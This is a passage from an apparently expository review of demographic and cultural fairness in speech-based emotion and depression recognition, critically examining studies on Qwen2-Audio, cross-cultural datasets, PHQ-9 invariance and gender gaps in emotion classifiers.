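All these repairs change what a model learns from the dataset. General audio models can be used without training them on the dataset. A user gives the model a clip and a list of possible emotions, then asks it to choose one. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio, an open model from 2024, this way on five datasets. Its F1 on CREMA-D was 77, close to the best specialised models. The table gives its differences between groups on CREMA-D in percentage points, averaged over pairs of groups.

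| Attribute | Rate of predicting each emotion | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.12 | 7.80 | 10.18 |
| Age | 1.92 | 5.01 | 15.62 |
| Ethnicity | 1.95 | 6.54 | 8.19 |

With six emotions, each makes up about 17% of the predictions, so a difference of 3 percentage points is nearly a fifth of the usual rate. D'Asaro and colleagues still read the first column as a sign of balanced predictions and conclude that the unfairness lies mainly in accuracy.

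The accuracy column also conflicts with the detection rates. A group's accuracy is the average of its detection rates, weighted by how common each emotion is, and CREMA-D's actors all perform nearly the same set of clips. An average detection gap of 5 points between age groups should therefore produce an accuracy gap of at most about 5 points, but the paper reports 15.62. On RAVDESS, where 12 women and 12 men perform the same eight emotions, the detection gap of 12.39 points limits the accuracy gap to at most 13, but the paper reports 46.58. The paper also counts 96 actors in CREMA-D, while other sources count 91. The detection rates are safer evidence than the accuracy figures, and they suggest moderate differences by gender, age and ethnicity, but they don't show which groups the models recognize better.

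A better split of the dataset could not reduce these gaps, because the researchers did not train the model on CREMA-D. They used the folds only to group the test results. Zhang, Chou and colleagues (2026) note in *VoxEmo* that Qwen2-Audio's developers have not disclosed what is in its 370,000 hours of training data, so outsiders cannot check the mix of speakers or rule out that the data include the test clips. A user can change the instructions, but this can also have a large effect on performance. Asking the model to transcribe the speech first lowered its F1 on CREMA-D by 46.7 points. The remaining option is to train the model further on suitable data, and then the balance of that data matters again.

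Newer commercial models show a similar gender gap. Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026), in *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, played synthetic speech to OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. The female and male voices spoke the same sentences in the same styles, such as cheerful or fearful. gpt-realtime-2 recognised the style for 71.4% of female voices and 65.2% of male ones, while gemini-3.1-flash-live recognised it for 73.0% and 67.9%.

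### A floor under the disparity

The same paper offers a mathematical reason why balanced data may not be enough. An encoder such as WavLM turns a recording into a list of numbers. Shamsaie and Modarressi assume that this list, after rescaling, is a sum of separate parts:

numbers = A × meaning + B × voice + C × expression + noise

The three factors are uncorrelated, and each varies along m directions in the space of possible lists. The groups differ only in voice and speak the same texts in the same styles, so the data are perfectly balanced. A probe, the simplest kind of classifier, takes a weighted sum of the numbers. If the directions for meaning overlap with those for voice, a probe looking for meaning also picks up some voice, and its average output differs between the groups. They prove that:

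average squared disparity ≥ ρ² × δ² × Λ / m

The disparity is the difference between the groups' average outputs. δ is the distance between the groups' average voices, and ρ² is the share of the probe that lies in the meaning directions. Λ measures the overlap between directions, from 0 when they are at right angles to 1 when they are identical.

This is an average over randomly chosen probes and randomly chosen differences between groups, so a particular probe can have no disparity. A second result applies to every probe sufficiently aligned with the meaning direction closest to voice, but only when the groups differ exactly along the matching voice direction. In that case, with WavLM's measured overlap and an alignment of 0.9, the disparity is at least 22% of δ.

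The proof applies to linear probes on a fixed encoder and bounds a difference in average output, a measure close to statistical parity. Such a difference need not mean more errors for one group, so the proof does not show that an entangled encoder makes unfairness unavoidable. The proof also concerns meaning, such as which sentence someone spoke. The same algebra would work for expression, but Shamsaie and Modarressi report an overlap only between voice and meaning.

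Shamsaie and Modarressi's main evidence is a correlation of 0.93 between Λ and the measured disparity across ten encoders. They call this an empirical finding, but a high correlation was to be expected because they averaged the disparity over thousands of probes and group differences, much as the formula does. *Emo-bias* found that bias in the pretrained network hardly predicted the gender gap, although it measured a different property of the network.

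The repair is more persuasive. It adds a small trainable network after the encoder, penalises overlap between the three kinds of information, and gives each voice profile equal weight in training. On real speech, it reduced the gender gap in average detection rate on CREMA-D from 4.4 to 1.8 points, and the gap in CCC for valence on MSP-Podcast from 0.07 to 0.03. For synthetic accents, the gap was 0.041 without the repair, 0.034 without the overlap penalty, 0.029 without balanced sampling and 0.019 with both. Balanced sampling helped, but changing the features as well reduced the gap further.

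### Speakers who stay hard to classify

Even perfect balance between women and men doesn't account for differences within each group. *Only Subsets Matters* (2026) examined the clips for which those differences cause problems. Its method first reduces gender bias and then adjusts the predictions so that similar clips get similar results. Most clips benefit, but a small set remains difficult to classify fairly. Those clips have extreme or unusual emotion ratings, vary more in sound, and come disproportionately from particular people.

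A few such speakers can create a gap between groups of equal size. Suppose a test has 20 women and 20 men, and a model is right 90% of the time for 38 of them and 40% of the time for the other two. If both are men, accuracy is 85% for men and 90% for women. Even if gender had no effect on accuracy, the two speakers would be of the same gender in 49% of such tests, producing a 5-point gap. In the first CREMA-D fold, one such speaker would lower the men's accuracy by 7 points, or the women's by 4.5.

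Testing more people would shrink these accidental gaps, but it would not remove a gap that arises because difficult speakers are more common in one group. If they make up 10% of men and 5% of women, the gap settles at 2.5 points as more people are tested.

Weighting clips by gender during training makes every man's clips count more, including those of men whose emotions the model already recognizes well, and adding more men mostly adds typical ones. Equal numbers of clips do even less to guarantee fairness. *Is It Still Fair?* (2025) used 24,466 clips from men and 24,552 from women in MSP-Podcast, but if a few people supply many of one gender's clips, the model learns mainly how those people sound.

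*Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition* argues that standard evaluations, which score the whole population at once, don't show how a model works for different speakers. Scores for each person would distinguish a model that is slightly worse for all men from one that fails badly for two of them. Better-balanced training data might help the first model, while the second may need recordings of those two men.

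## Emotion and depression recognition across cultures

MSP-Podcast and CREMA-D contain only English speech, so results on them can't show how well a model works for people who speak another language or express emotion differently. The emotion task of AVEC 2019 tested this with an unmatched split, which left one group out of the training set and included it in the test set.

### German, Hungarian and Chinese video chats

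The recordings come from SEWA, a collection of video chats between pairs of friends or relatives. Each pair watched commercials and then discussed the last one, an advert for a water tap, for up to three minutes. They used their own webcams and microphones. Ringeval and colleagues put 34 German and 34 Hungarian speakers in the training set and 14 of each in the development set. The test set had 16 Germans, 18 Hungarians and 70 Chinese speakers. The table gives the organisers' baseline results, measured by CCC.

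| Input | Arousal: German | Hungarian | Chinese | Valence: German | Hungarian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial movements | .562 | .527 | .355 | .627 | .459 | .468 |
| Face network (VGG) | .505 | .396 | .297 | .646 | .548 | .398 |
| Voice measurements | .293 | .272 | .100 | .309 | .166 | .267 |
| All inputs combined | .517 | .525 | .238 | .622 | .397 | .423 |

The first row uses the strength of 17 action units, and the second uses features from a neural network trained on faces. For arousal, the models did worse on the Chinese speakers with every input. The score from facial movements is about a third lower than the average for the two groups the models were trained on, and the score from the voice is about two thirds lower. Ringeval and colleagues conclude that facial expressions of emotion are largely universal and vocal ones less so. They point out that in Mandarin the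 pitch of a syllable helps to determine which word it is, so a model can't use pitch to recognize emotion in the same way.

The valence results don't fit this account. The models using facial movements scored lower on Hungarians, who made up half the training speakers, than on Chinese speakers, who were absent from training. The models using voice also scored lower on Hungarians, even though Mandarin is a tonal language and Hungarian is not. Only the face network scored clearly higher on Hungarians than on Chinese speakers. For valence from facial movements, the gap between Germans and Hungarians (.168) is slightly larger than the gap between Germans and Chinese speakers (.159), although the organisers describe the German and Hungarian cultures as "Western European cultures".

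Equal numbers of training speakers therefore did not produce equal results. The lower Hungarian score is unlikely to be due to the particular 18 speakers tested, because the development set has different speakers and its scores, .639 for Germans and .463 for Hungarians, are close to those on the test set.

The development set was also a poor guide for choosing a model. On its German and Hungarian speakers, combining all inputs gave the best arousal score, .614 compared with .531 for facial movements alone. On the test set, the combination made no difference for Hungarians, but it lowered the score by .045 for Germans and by .117, a third of their score, for Chinese speakers. A developer who followed the development results would have picked a model that was much worse for Chinese speakers without knowing it, because the development set included none.

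### Recordings, raters and the missing comparison

These groups differ in more than culture. The German training recordings last 93 minutes in total and the Hungarian ones 68, so Germans supplied 58% of the training material even though the two groups had the same number of people. This could have lowered the Hungarian results, but length alone is a poor explanation for the valence gap because the same recordings produced nearly equal arousal scores. The Chinese speakers' recordings average 2.8 minutes each, close to the German average. Home microphones, lighting and background noise may also have differed between countries, and noise particularly harms voice features.

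The labels also come from different people. Six German raters judged the German chats, five Hungarian raters the Hungarian ones and six Chinese raters the Chinese ones. Native raters are a sensible choice, since people judge speakers from their own culture more accurately, but a difference in how raters use the scale then can't be told apart from a difference in how speakers express emotion. For example, a model whose predictions correlate at 0.6 with the labels, with a standard deviation of 0.15 for both, has a CCC of 0.60 if the averages agree. If another culture's raters place everyone 0.15 higher, the CCC drops to 0.40 without any change in the speakers' behaviour. That drop is about the size of the fall from German to Chinese arousal. Asking each team of raters to judge some chats from all three cultures would separate the two explanations.

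The design also has no model trained on Chinese speakers, so the lower arousal score could mean either that the models needed Chinese examples or that arousal is harder to predict in these recordings whatever the training data. The Hungarian valence scores show that a group can be hard to predict even when it is well represented.

There is some evidence that including a cultural group in the training data improves recognition for that group. In the previous year's competition, the training data were all German. After the organisers added Hungarian speakers, the best Hungarian scores rose by 17.3% for arousal and 13.3% for valence, compared with 7.25% and 8.25% for the Germans. The organisers had also switched to a newer version of the face-tracking software, which may account for part of the rise in both groups.

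### American and Chinese depression interviews

Cameron and colleagues compared gender fairness in two countries, using the 275 American interviews in E-DAIC and 78 Chinese ones in the Chinese Multimodal Depression Corpus (CMDC). They trained seven simple classifiers separately on each dataset, with the matched folds described earlier. These results are for the one they judged best, a small neural network. Disparate impact is again the women's rate of positive predictions divided by the men's.

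| Input | US: accuracy | Gap | Disparate impact | China: accuracy | Gap | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | .69 | .05 | 1.00 | .93 | .07 | 0.69 |
| Transcript | .70 | .02 | 1.08 | .79 | .10 | 1.10 |
| Face | .61 | .02 | 1.14 | .98 | .07 | 1.00 |
| All three | .68 | .06 | 1.03 | .96 | .03 | 0.92 |

The American models are no more accurate than always answering "not depressed", which would be right for 69% of E-DAIC's participants, or 76% by the dataset's own labels. The models look fairer, especially with voice, but a constant answer would also look perfectly fair.

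The two columns for disparate impact probably don't measure the same thing either. On the American data, the voice model has an F1 of .80 and an accuracy of .69. With so few depressed participants, F1 for detecting depression could not exceed about .67 at that accuracy, so "positive" there must mean *not* depressed. The figures for the Chinese data fit the usual meaning, in which "positive" means depressed. If the ratios follow the same convention as F1, the American ones are misleadingly close to 1. For example, a model that cleared 83% of women and 77% of men would have a ratio of 1.08, but it would flag 17% of women and 23% of men as depressed, a ratio of 0.74.

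The lowest ratios on the Chinese data come from voice recordings. Two of the other classifiers, a linear support vector machine and logistic regression, have a disparate impact of 0.51, with an accuracy of 94% and an accuracy gap of only .03. Differences in how common depression is among the men and women in the data don't explain this ratio, because the rates are nearly equal. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Multilingual Depression Detection and Severity Assessment* (Xian, Ni and Wang, 2025) reports 18 depressed people among CMDC's 53 women (34%) and 8 among its 25 men (32%). A perfect detector would therefore have a ratio of 1.06.

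The 0.51 ratio is also hard to reconcile with the 94% accuracy. A model that accurate makes about five mistakes on 78 people. Even if all five were healthy men wrongly flagged, the ratio would be 0.65, so the published figure can't come from counting the pooled predictions. Still, all seven voice classifiers have ratios below 1, from 0.44 to 0.75, so they probably flag women less often than they should relative to men. One possible reason is that depression in CMDC was associated with different changes in women's and men's voices, which Cameron and colleagues found most consistently in how the sound's energy is spread over frequencies. However, that finding and all seven ratios depend on the same eight depressed men.

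The results for faces come from even fewer people. According to *Depression Diagnosis and Analysis via Multimodal Multi-order Factor Fusion* (2023), only 45 CMDC participants have complete recordings, 19 of them depressed. An accuracy of .98 therefore means that 44 of the 45 people were classified correctly, and one mistake in a group of 15 produces an accuracy gap of .07.

### Why the comparison cannot isolate culture

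Cameron and colleagues considered whether depression is outwardly more visible in China than in the United States. They could not test this because the two datasets differ in too many other ways. CMDC's participants answered 12 clinician-approved questions, while E-DAIC's chatted with a virtual interviewer. The researchers considered these methods too different even to compare the datasets statistically.

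CMDC and E-DAIC also differ in recruitment. CMDC's participants are either patients with major depression or healthy volunteers. E-DAIC's participants were recruited through advertisements, so many have mild symptoms on either side of the cutoff. Such people are harder to classify in any country.

Age is another likely cause of the high Chinese accuracy. CMDC's patients are 19 to 30 years old, while the healthy volunteers are 20 to 60. A model could label everyone who looks or sounds older than 30 as healthy and never be wrong on this dataset. Matching the folds on gender and diagnosis leaves this link between age and diagnosis in every fold. A model that relied on it would label a depressed 50-year-old as healthy.

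Xian and colleagues provide evidence that the interviews themselves also affect the results. They gave transcripts to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, without training it on either dataset or giving it labelled examples, so it can't have learned the age pattern from CMDC. It detected all the CMDC patients and correctly identified 77% of the healthy volunteers. On the American interviews, it detected 59% of cases and correctly identified 87% of the others. The CMDC patients' answers to clinical questions probably revealed a lot about their condition. The American test was also harder because 82 of its 125 "depressed" participants had only mild symptoms.

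As a remedy, Cameron and colleagues propose recording people in several countries with one clinically approved procedure. Patients and controls in each country would need to be similar in age, or the dataset would repeat CMDC's problem.

### From English to Mandarin and back

A stricter test is to train a model in one language and use it in another. Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues did this in *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech* (July 2026), using 122 E-DAIC participants and the 52 Mandarin speakers in MODMA. They processed three-second clips with WavLM and trained several classifiers on the output. No speaker appeared in more than one set.

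Their own method, CLeaD, tries to make depressed speakers resemble one another across languages. Besides the usual classification error, it minimises an alignment loss for every clip:

alignment loss = − average over p of log( exp(z·z_p / 0.1) / Σ exp(z·z_a / 0.1) )

Here z is the clip's position in a space that the model learns, p runs over the clips with the same diagnosis, and a runs over all other clips in the batch. The loss is small when clips with the same diagnosis are close together and clips with different diagnoses are far apart. It can align English and Mandarin only if a batch contains both, because it then pulls clips of depressed English speakers and depressed Mandarin speakers towards each other.

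The table gives F1 for depressed clips. The last column shows roughly what a model would score by labeling everyone as depressed. That score depends on the share of test speakers who are depressed, which is 6 of 23 in English and 5 of 10 in Mandarin.

| Training → test | Linear classifier | CLeaD without alignment | CLeaD | Flagging everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English → English | .66 | .62 | .64 | .41 |
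| Mandarin → English | .42 | .48 | .51 | .41 |
| Both → English | .60 | .50 | .49 | .41 |
| Mandarin → Mandarin | .48 | .53 | .52 | .67 |
| English → Mandarin | .24 | .21 | .33 | .67 |
| Both → Mandarin | .49 | .50 | .49 | .67 |

Transfer appears to work better from Mandarin to English than the other way round. But even models trained on Mandarin score lower on the ten Mandarin test speakers than always giving the same answer would, so the change of language alone can't explain the low English-to-Mandarin result. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the asymmetry may come from the difference between E-DAIC's spontaneous conversation and MODMA's more structured speech.

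The linear classifier trained on English flagged none of the ten Mandarin speakers, five of whom were depressed. After training on both languages, it found three of the five without flagging any healthy speakers. Including Mandarin speakers in training helped considerably, while alignment added little. Across four WavLM layers, each tested on the same five depressed speakers, CLeaD made 13 of 20 possible detections, compared with 10 without the alignment loss and 12 for logistic regression. Even after alignment, a simple classifier could identify the language of 84.0% of the clips, down from 89.2%. Always guessing English would be right for 71.6%.

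Testing all 52 Mandarin speakers one at a time gives steadier results. F1 per speaker was .76 for the linear classifier, .64 for CLeaD and .62 without alignment. Labelling every speaker as depressed would score .61. When the researchers deliberately introduced speaker leakage, F1 on Mandarin rose from .628 to .856, a larger effect than any of these methods had.

They also found that a larger version of WavLM improved English results and worsened Mandarin ones, perhaps because training on 94,000 hours of English had made it more specialised in that language. This held at every layer for the ten test speakers. It did not always hold for all 52 speakers, where the larger version raised CLeaD's score from .64 to .69 but lowered the linear classifier's from .76 to .65.

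### How much tone explains

Depressed people often speak with less variation in pitch. Mandarin's tones can hide this flattening, so a model trained on English may misjudge Mandarin speech. This is a plausible explanation for poor transfer between the two languages. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Computational Markers of Depressive Behavior*, cite a model trained on English that was 48.72% accurate on Mandarin, about chance, and contrast this with more consistent transfer among European languages.

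The other example is weaker. The same architecture reached an F1 of 81% when trained on a Chinese dataset and 67% when trained on DAIC-WOZ. This shows that results vary by dataset, but the better result was for Chinese, the tonal language.

Tao and colleagues' experiment shows that Mandarin's tones don't prevent depression detection within the language. They took a method developed on Italian speech, which combines recordings of the same person reading aloud and answering questions, and retrained it on Mandarin speech from MODMA. Over 50 runs, F1 averaged 82% to 85%, depending on whether the questions were neutral, positive or negative. The best single run reached 89.6%. They call this cross-linguistic robustness, but they transferred only the method and didn't test a trained model on speakers of another language.

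MODMA is one of the few depression datasets in which women and men have about the same rate of depression, apparently by accident. Seven of its 16 women and 16 of its 36 men are depressed, or 44% of each, so unequal depression rates could not cause a gender gap in a model trained on it. Neither of these two studies reports results for women and men separately.

### Faces that transfer better than they should

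Models that use faces avoid the problem of tone, though speaking still moves the mouth. Sadeghi and colleagues used E-DAIC and videos of 256 people in a German trial, half of whom had clinically diagnosed depression. The German participants did tasks on a smartphone, such as watching videos of themselves or rejecting negative thoughts aloud. The researchers trained models on facial movements, head position and gaze in each country and tested them in the other.

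The best model trained on German data had an AUC of .70 on the official E-DAIC test set, while a model trained on E-DAIC reached only .58. If culture were the main obstacle, the E-DAIC model should have scored higher. But the test set has only 56 people, 17 of them depressed, so an AUC of .70 has a 95% interval of about .54 to .86, and the difference between the two models could be due to chance. When models were trained on E-DAIC and tested on German data, the most reliable test gave an AUC of .57. Some smaller German test groups gave much higher values, including one of 1.00, but none of these groups had more than 13 people.

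Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that the task people do during the recording matters most for transfer, and that passive tasks transfer best. A strength of their design is that it compares tasks performed by the same Germans, which keeps language and nationality fixed. The evidence for the passive task is less clear. The .70 comes from the passive phase with all participants pooled. With only one of the trial's four treatment groups, the passive phase gave .60 and .62, while the active phases gave between .55 and .67. The larger training set may therefore explain the best result. The two countries' samples also differ in gender, with women making up 69% of the Germans and 38% of the Americans.

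A model can also rank people correctly in a new population but use the wrong cutoff. The E-DAIC model with the perfect AUC had an average F1 of only .33 because it put everyone in the same class. Depression was less common and milder in its training sample. Like the English model that flagged no Mandarin speakers, it might be usable with just a new cutoff based on data from local people.

### A pooled score across two languages

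In *Speech-Based Depressive Mood Detection in the Presence of Multiple Sclerosis*, Gonzalez-Machorro, Reichel and colleagues (2025) trained models on DAIC-WOZ and tested them on English speakers and on 50 Swiss German patients with multiple sclerosis. Language, country, illness and questionnaire change at once in this comparison, and multiple sclerosis can slow and distort speech. Only four of the 50 patients had depression.

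The best model's average detection rate over depressed and non-depressed people was 74%, which the researchers describe as good transfer. That figure pools the Swiss patients with the English test speakers, who include 13 of the 17 depressed people. The model detected 13 of the 17 (76%). On the English speakers alone, the same type of classifier with the same features and training data detected all 13 depressed people. If both results come from the same trained model, it detected none of the four depressed Swiss patients.

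### Country, language, ethnicity and culture

These studies use "culture" to mean different things. SEWA's three cultures are three nationalities, each with its own language. Pattanayak and colleagues compare languages, but their English speakers all live in the United States and their Mandarin speakers in China. None of these comparisons can show whether a model would fail for a Chinese American who speaks English, or for a German of Turkish descent.

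People in the same country can speak different languages. Arthurs, Steele and colleagues (2012), in *Are Scores on English and French Versions of the PHQ-9 Comparable?*, studied Canadian patients who filled in the same questionnaire in English or French. Speakers of one language can also belong to many ethnic groups, and E-DAIC's African American, Hispanic and white participants all count as "American" in a comparison with China. The race labels in face databases are different again, since they describe only how a person looks in a photograph.

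How a developer should address a gap depends on its cause. If the cause is language, recruiting more speakers of that language should help, whatever their nationality. If it is a custom about showing emotion in front of strangers, speakers of the same language from another country may help little. If it is the microphone or the interview questions, recruiting more people will not help.

### Whether a score of 10 means the same everywhere

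Comparing depression models across cultures also assumes that the labels mean the same thing in each culture. Cameron and colleagues cite a study in which Koreans were far more likely than Americans to show low energy or poor concentration. They cite another in which Japanese students scored as more depressed than American students because they reported fewer positive feelings, although they may not have been more depressed.

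Researchers test for measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying severity give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. First, the same questions must cluster together in each group. Next, each question must be as strongly related to severity in one group as in another. Finally, people with the same severity must give the same average answer to each question across groups, which justifies comparing the groups' average scores. Zhou, Xu and Rief (2020), in *Are comparisons of mental disorders between Chinese and German students possible?*, treat invariance as a prerequisite for comparing the two countries.

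Much of the evidence suggests that the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, works similarly across cultural groups. *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9* compared 1,670 Germans without a migration background with 307 Turkish immigrants in Germany. Some questions, including those on sleep, appetite and loss of interest, worked differently by language or ethnicity, but the differences had no notable effect on the total score. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) examined Dutch, Ghanaian, Turkish, Moroccan and two Surinamese groups in Amsterdam. *Adaptation to San Martín Quechua and psychometric analysis*, a study of the questionnaire in an indigenous language of Peru, reports that the PHQ-9 proved invariant across these Amsterdam groups.

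Most of this evidence comes from within one country. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* analysed answers from 30,449 Peruvians and found that scores are comparable between women and men and between age groups. The Quechua study compared Quechua speakers with one another by age, sex and education. Neither study establishes that a score of 10 means the same for a Peruvian as for an American, and the finding for Turkish immigrants in Germany may not hold for people in Turkey. None of these studies compares Americans with people in China, which is the comparison needed for E-DAIC, CMDC and MODMA.

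Invariance tests also cannot detect when everyone in a group understates all symptoms to a similar degree, perhaps because of stigma. Their answers look exactly like those of a less depressed group, so the questionnaire passes the test even though the labels miss some of the group's depressed people, as with the men in the earlier example. Only an independent assessment, such as a clinician's diagnosis, can expose the problem, and a clinician's judgment may be culturally biased too.

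The German trial has such diagnoses. Participants filled in the PHQ-8 at home before their visit, and 31 of the 128 people without depression scored 10 or more. Only one of them did so on the PHQ-9, even though the PHQ-9 has an extra question that can only add points. About 20 of the patients scored below 10 on each questionnaire. Even within one country, the setting and timing of a questionnaire can change the labels of about a quarter of the participants without depression. When Sadeghi and colleagues replaced the German diagnoses with the PHQ-8 cutoff, so that both countries used the same definition of depression, transfer did not consistently improve.

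## Emotions that women and men report about themselves

Sadeghi and colleagues could check questionnaire scores against diagnoses, but most emotion datasets have only outside raters' labels. Researchers can't tell from those labels alone whether the raters misread one group more often than another. One way to check is to compare a model's answers with people's own reports.

### TalkLife posts and their mood tags

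Users of TalkLife, a social network for sharing feelings, tag each post with their mood. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used these tags to test whether classifiers recognize emotions equally well in women's and men's posts. They considered two hypotheses. Classifiers might do worse on women, as many machine-learning systems do, because there are fewer women in the training data. Or they might do worse on men, who on average express emotion less and find it harder to describe their feelings.

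They preregistered the design, fixing the methods and significance thresholds in advance. From 6.6 million posts written between 2011 and 2019, they kept those that had one of 16 mood tags, were neither very short nor very long, and came from users registered as female or male. This left 1,711,514 posts by 146,883 people. They analysed the 16 tags separately, then grouped them into five emotions (sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness), and finally into positive and negative.

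At all three levels, they checked only whether a classifier got the sentiment right, so labelling an angry post as fearful did not count as an error. A valence error is a positive answer for a negative post, or the reverse. A salience error is a neutral answer for a post that its writer tagged with an emotion. Each error rate excludes posts with the other kind of error. If a classifier calls a third of negative posts positive, a third neutral and a third negative, both rates are 50%, although two thirds of its answers are wrong.

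The preregistered analysis covered six neural network classifiers and three dictionary classifiers, which count words from fixed lists. The table shows how many comparisons had a significantly higher valence error for one gender.

| Level | Comparisons | Higher for men | Higher for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 | 0 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 | 0 |

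With this many posts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The test treats posts as independent, although each person wrote about 12 on average, so the p-values are probably too small. The gap's consistent direction is stronger evidence, though all nine classifiers labeled the same posts. One dictionary, the NRC lexicon, seemed to label women's negative posts neutral more often than men's, but the difference was not significant.

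Smirnov and colleagues also tested nine language models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. All nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. These tests were not preregistered, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory. To protect users' privacy, they ran only models small enough to use on their own computers, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

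### How large the gap is

Smirnov and colleagues express the gap as a "bias attribution factor":

factor = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

Here e is the total error rate for women and Δ is the additional error for men. The factor therefore measures how much more often, in relative terms, a model correctly classifies the sentiment of women's posts than of men's. These values are averages over the models.

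| Emotion | Factor for each mood tag |
|---|---|
| Happiness | Excited 23.7%, Happy 9.7% |
| Sadness | Lonely 15.5%, Sad 8.6% |
| Affection | Supportive 13.8%, Caring 13.3%, Loving 7.4% |
| Fear | Anxious 12.4%, Nervous 12.1%, Worried 11.7%, Afraid 9.1%, Stressed 8.5% |
| Anger | Furious 16.6%, Angry 5.3%, Frustrated 4.1%, Annoyed 3.8% |

The average over the 16 tags is 11%, but it varies widely between models and tags. Of the combinations, 48% exceed 10%, and the highest reach about 50%. The factor for "Furious" is three times that for "Angry", which is hard to explain if men's anger is simply difficult to read. Women and men may use "Furious" for different kinds of post.

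Researchers often use these classifiers to compare the mood of two groups, or of one population before and after an event. Smirnov and colleagues warn that a change in the share of women could look like a change in mood. To show how large reported mood changes are, they cite a 20% rise in anxiety after the election of a Spanish prime minister, a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant, and an 80% rise in anger after the Hanau shootings in Germany.

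However, the factor describes the most extreme case, a switch from only men to only women. Based on the average factors for "Anxious", "Sad" and "Angry", that switch would raise measured anxiety by about 12%, sadness by 9% and anger by 5%. If the share of women rose from 40% to 60%, the average factor of 11% would produce an increase of only about 2%. The bias could therefore explain small differences, or larger ones between groups with very different gender mixes, but it is unlikely to explain the three events.

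The formula also ignores false detections, which can offset part of the gap. Suppose half of each gender's posts are negative. A classifier detects 80% of women's negative posts and 75% of men's, but also mislabels 10% of women's positive posts and 12% of men's as negative. The factor is 6.7%, but the measured share of negative posts is 45% for women and 43.5% for men, a relative difference of 3.4%. Some offset is likely on TalkLife, because the classifiers also made more errors on men's positive posts than on women's.

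Errors do not cancel out for individuals. If a support service found 80% of the posts by lonely women, and that rate was 15.5% higher than its rate for men, it would find 69% of the posts by lonely men.

### How shared rater errors hide a gap

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men write one post each, and half of each group report being sad. Raters recognise 450 of the women's 500 sad posts but only 350 of the men's 500, perhaps because more of the men write "done with today" than "I feel awful". The raters label all the other posts correctly. A model trained on these labels can learn that "done with today" isn't sad, even if its training data doesn't include the writers' gender.

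Suppose the model's labels match 90% of the raters' labels in each group, both for sad posts and for other posts, and the mismatches are random.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Sad, by their own report | 500 | 500 |
| Sad, according to raters | 450 | 350 |
| Accuracy against raters' labels | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate against raters' labels | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy against own reports | 86% | 78% |
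| Detection rate against own reports | 82% | 66% |

The groups are equal in size, and the result would be the same with perfectly matched, speaker-independent sets. The model also satisfies equal opportunity when measured against the raters' labels. It misses 34% of sad men and 18% of sad women, a gap that is visible only when its predictions are compared with the writers' own reports.

Balancing the posts by group and label would not fix this. Even if a developer selected posts so that raters had labelled the same share of women and men sad, the sad men whom the raters missed would still count as not sad. A statistical parity check would at least show that the model flags 46% of women and 38% of men. But the raters' labels show a similar difference, so the developer might conclude that the women really were sadder.

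### Evidence that raters make such errors

*Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021) found errors of this kind in labels for faces. Chen and Joo used software to find faces with the two muscle movements that define a smile, raised cheeks and raised lip corners. Among AffectNet's manually labelled faces with both movements, raters called 86.0% of the women and 77.8% of the men happy. In RAF-DB, the figures were 90.5% and 80.8%. Raters were also more likely to call men angry than women when the relevant movements were the same.

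Chen and Joo trained a model on ExpW, another set of web photographs with the same problem, and tested it on studio photographs in which 36.3% of each gender were happy. The model classified 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men as happy. After they changed the training labels to remove the difference between women and men with the same facial movements, the figures were 36.6% and 36.0%. They also balanced the number of training images for each combination of gender and movements, so the new labels may not account for the whole improvement. In a separate comparison, four existing methods of reducing bias left between 49% and 129% of the original gap.

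Raters of text often don't know the writer's gender but may still understand one gender's writing less well. Smirnov and colleagues tested this on enISEAR, a dataset introduced in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019). Its 1,001 English descriptions come from people who were each given an emotion and described an event that had made them feel it. Five raters read each description without the emotion word and chose from seven emotions.

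The raters were wrong about 27.8% of the time for men and 23.6% for women. When the majority decided the label, the error rates were 23.4% and 18.2%. The second comparison is safer because five people reading the same sentence tend to make the same mistake, but its p-value of 0.047 is only just below 0.05. The result also can't show whether the raters misjudged the men's descriptions or the descriptions contained fewer clues to the emotion.

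Rater errors may depend on the emotion as well as the writer's gender. In *Less Is More?*, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) studied 500 raters and 250 ambiguous texts and found that raters identified the right emotion more often when it fitted a gender stereotype. Telling raters about the writer's demographics did not generally help.

Choosing different raters may not help much either. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender across NLP Tasks* found few significant differences between women's and men's labels in four datasets. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared raters' labels with those of the people who wrote 729 social media posts. Raters who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had an average F1 of 0.32, compared with 0.28 for raters who differed on at least two of these.

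### A gap without outside raters

Rater errors can't explain the whole TalkLife gap. Aroyehun, Malik and colleagues (2023) trained LEIA, one of the nine preregistered classifiers, on more than six million posts from Vent, another network where people tag their own feelings. LEIA still made more valence errors on men's posts, although no outside rater had labelled its training data. The three dictionary methods did too, and they don't learn from labelled posts.

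A simpler explanation for the dictionaries' gap is that men's posts contain fewer of the listed words or use them in less typical ways. LEIA could have a gap for the same reason, or because women wrote most of its training posts. Rater errors may still add to the gap in the other networks. Comparing their gaps with LEIA's would not show how much these errors add, because both their training texts and their labels differ from LEIA's.

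### Errors in people's own reports

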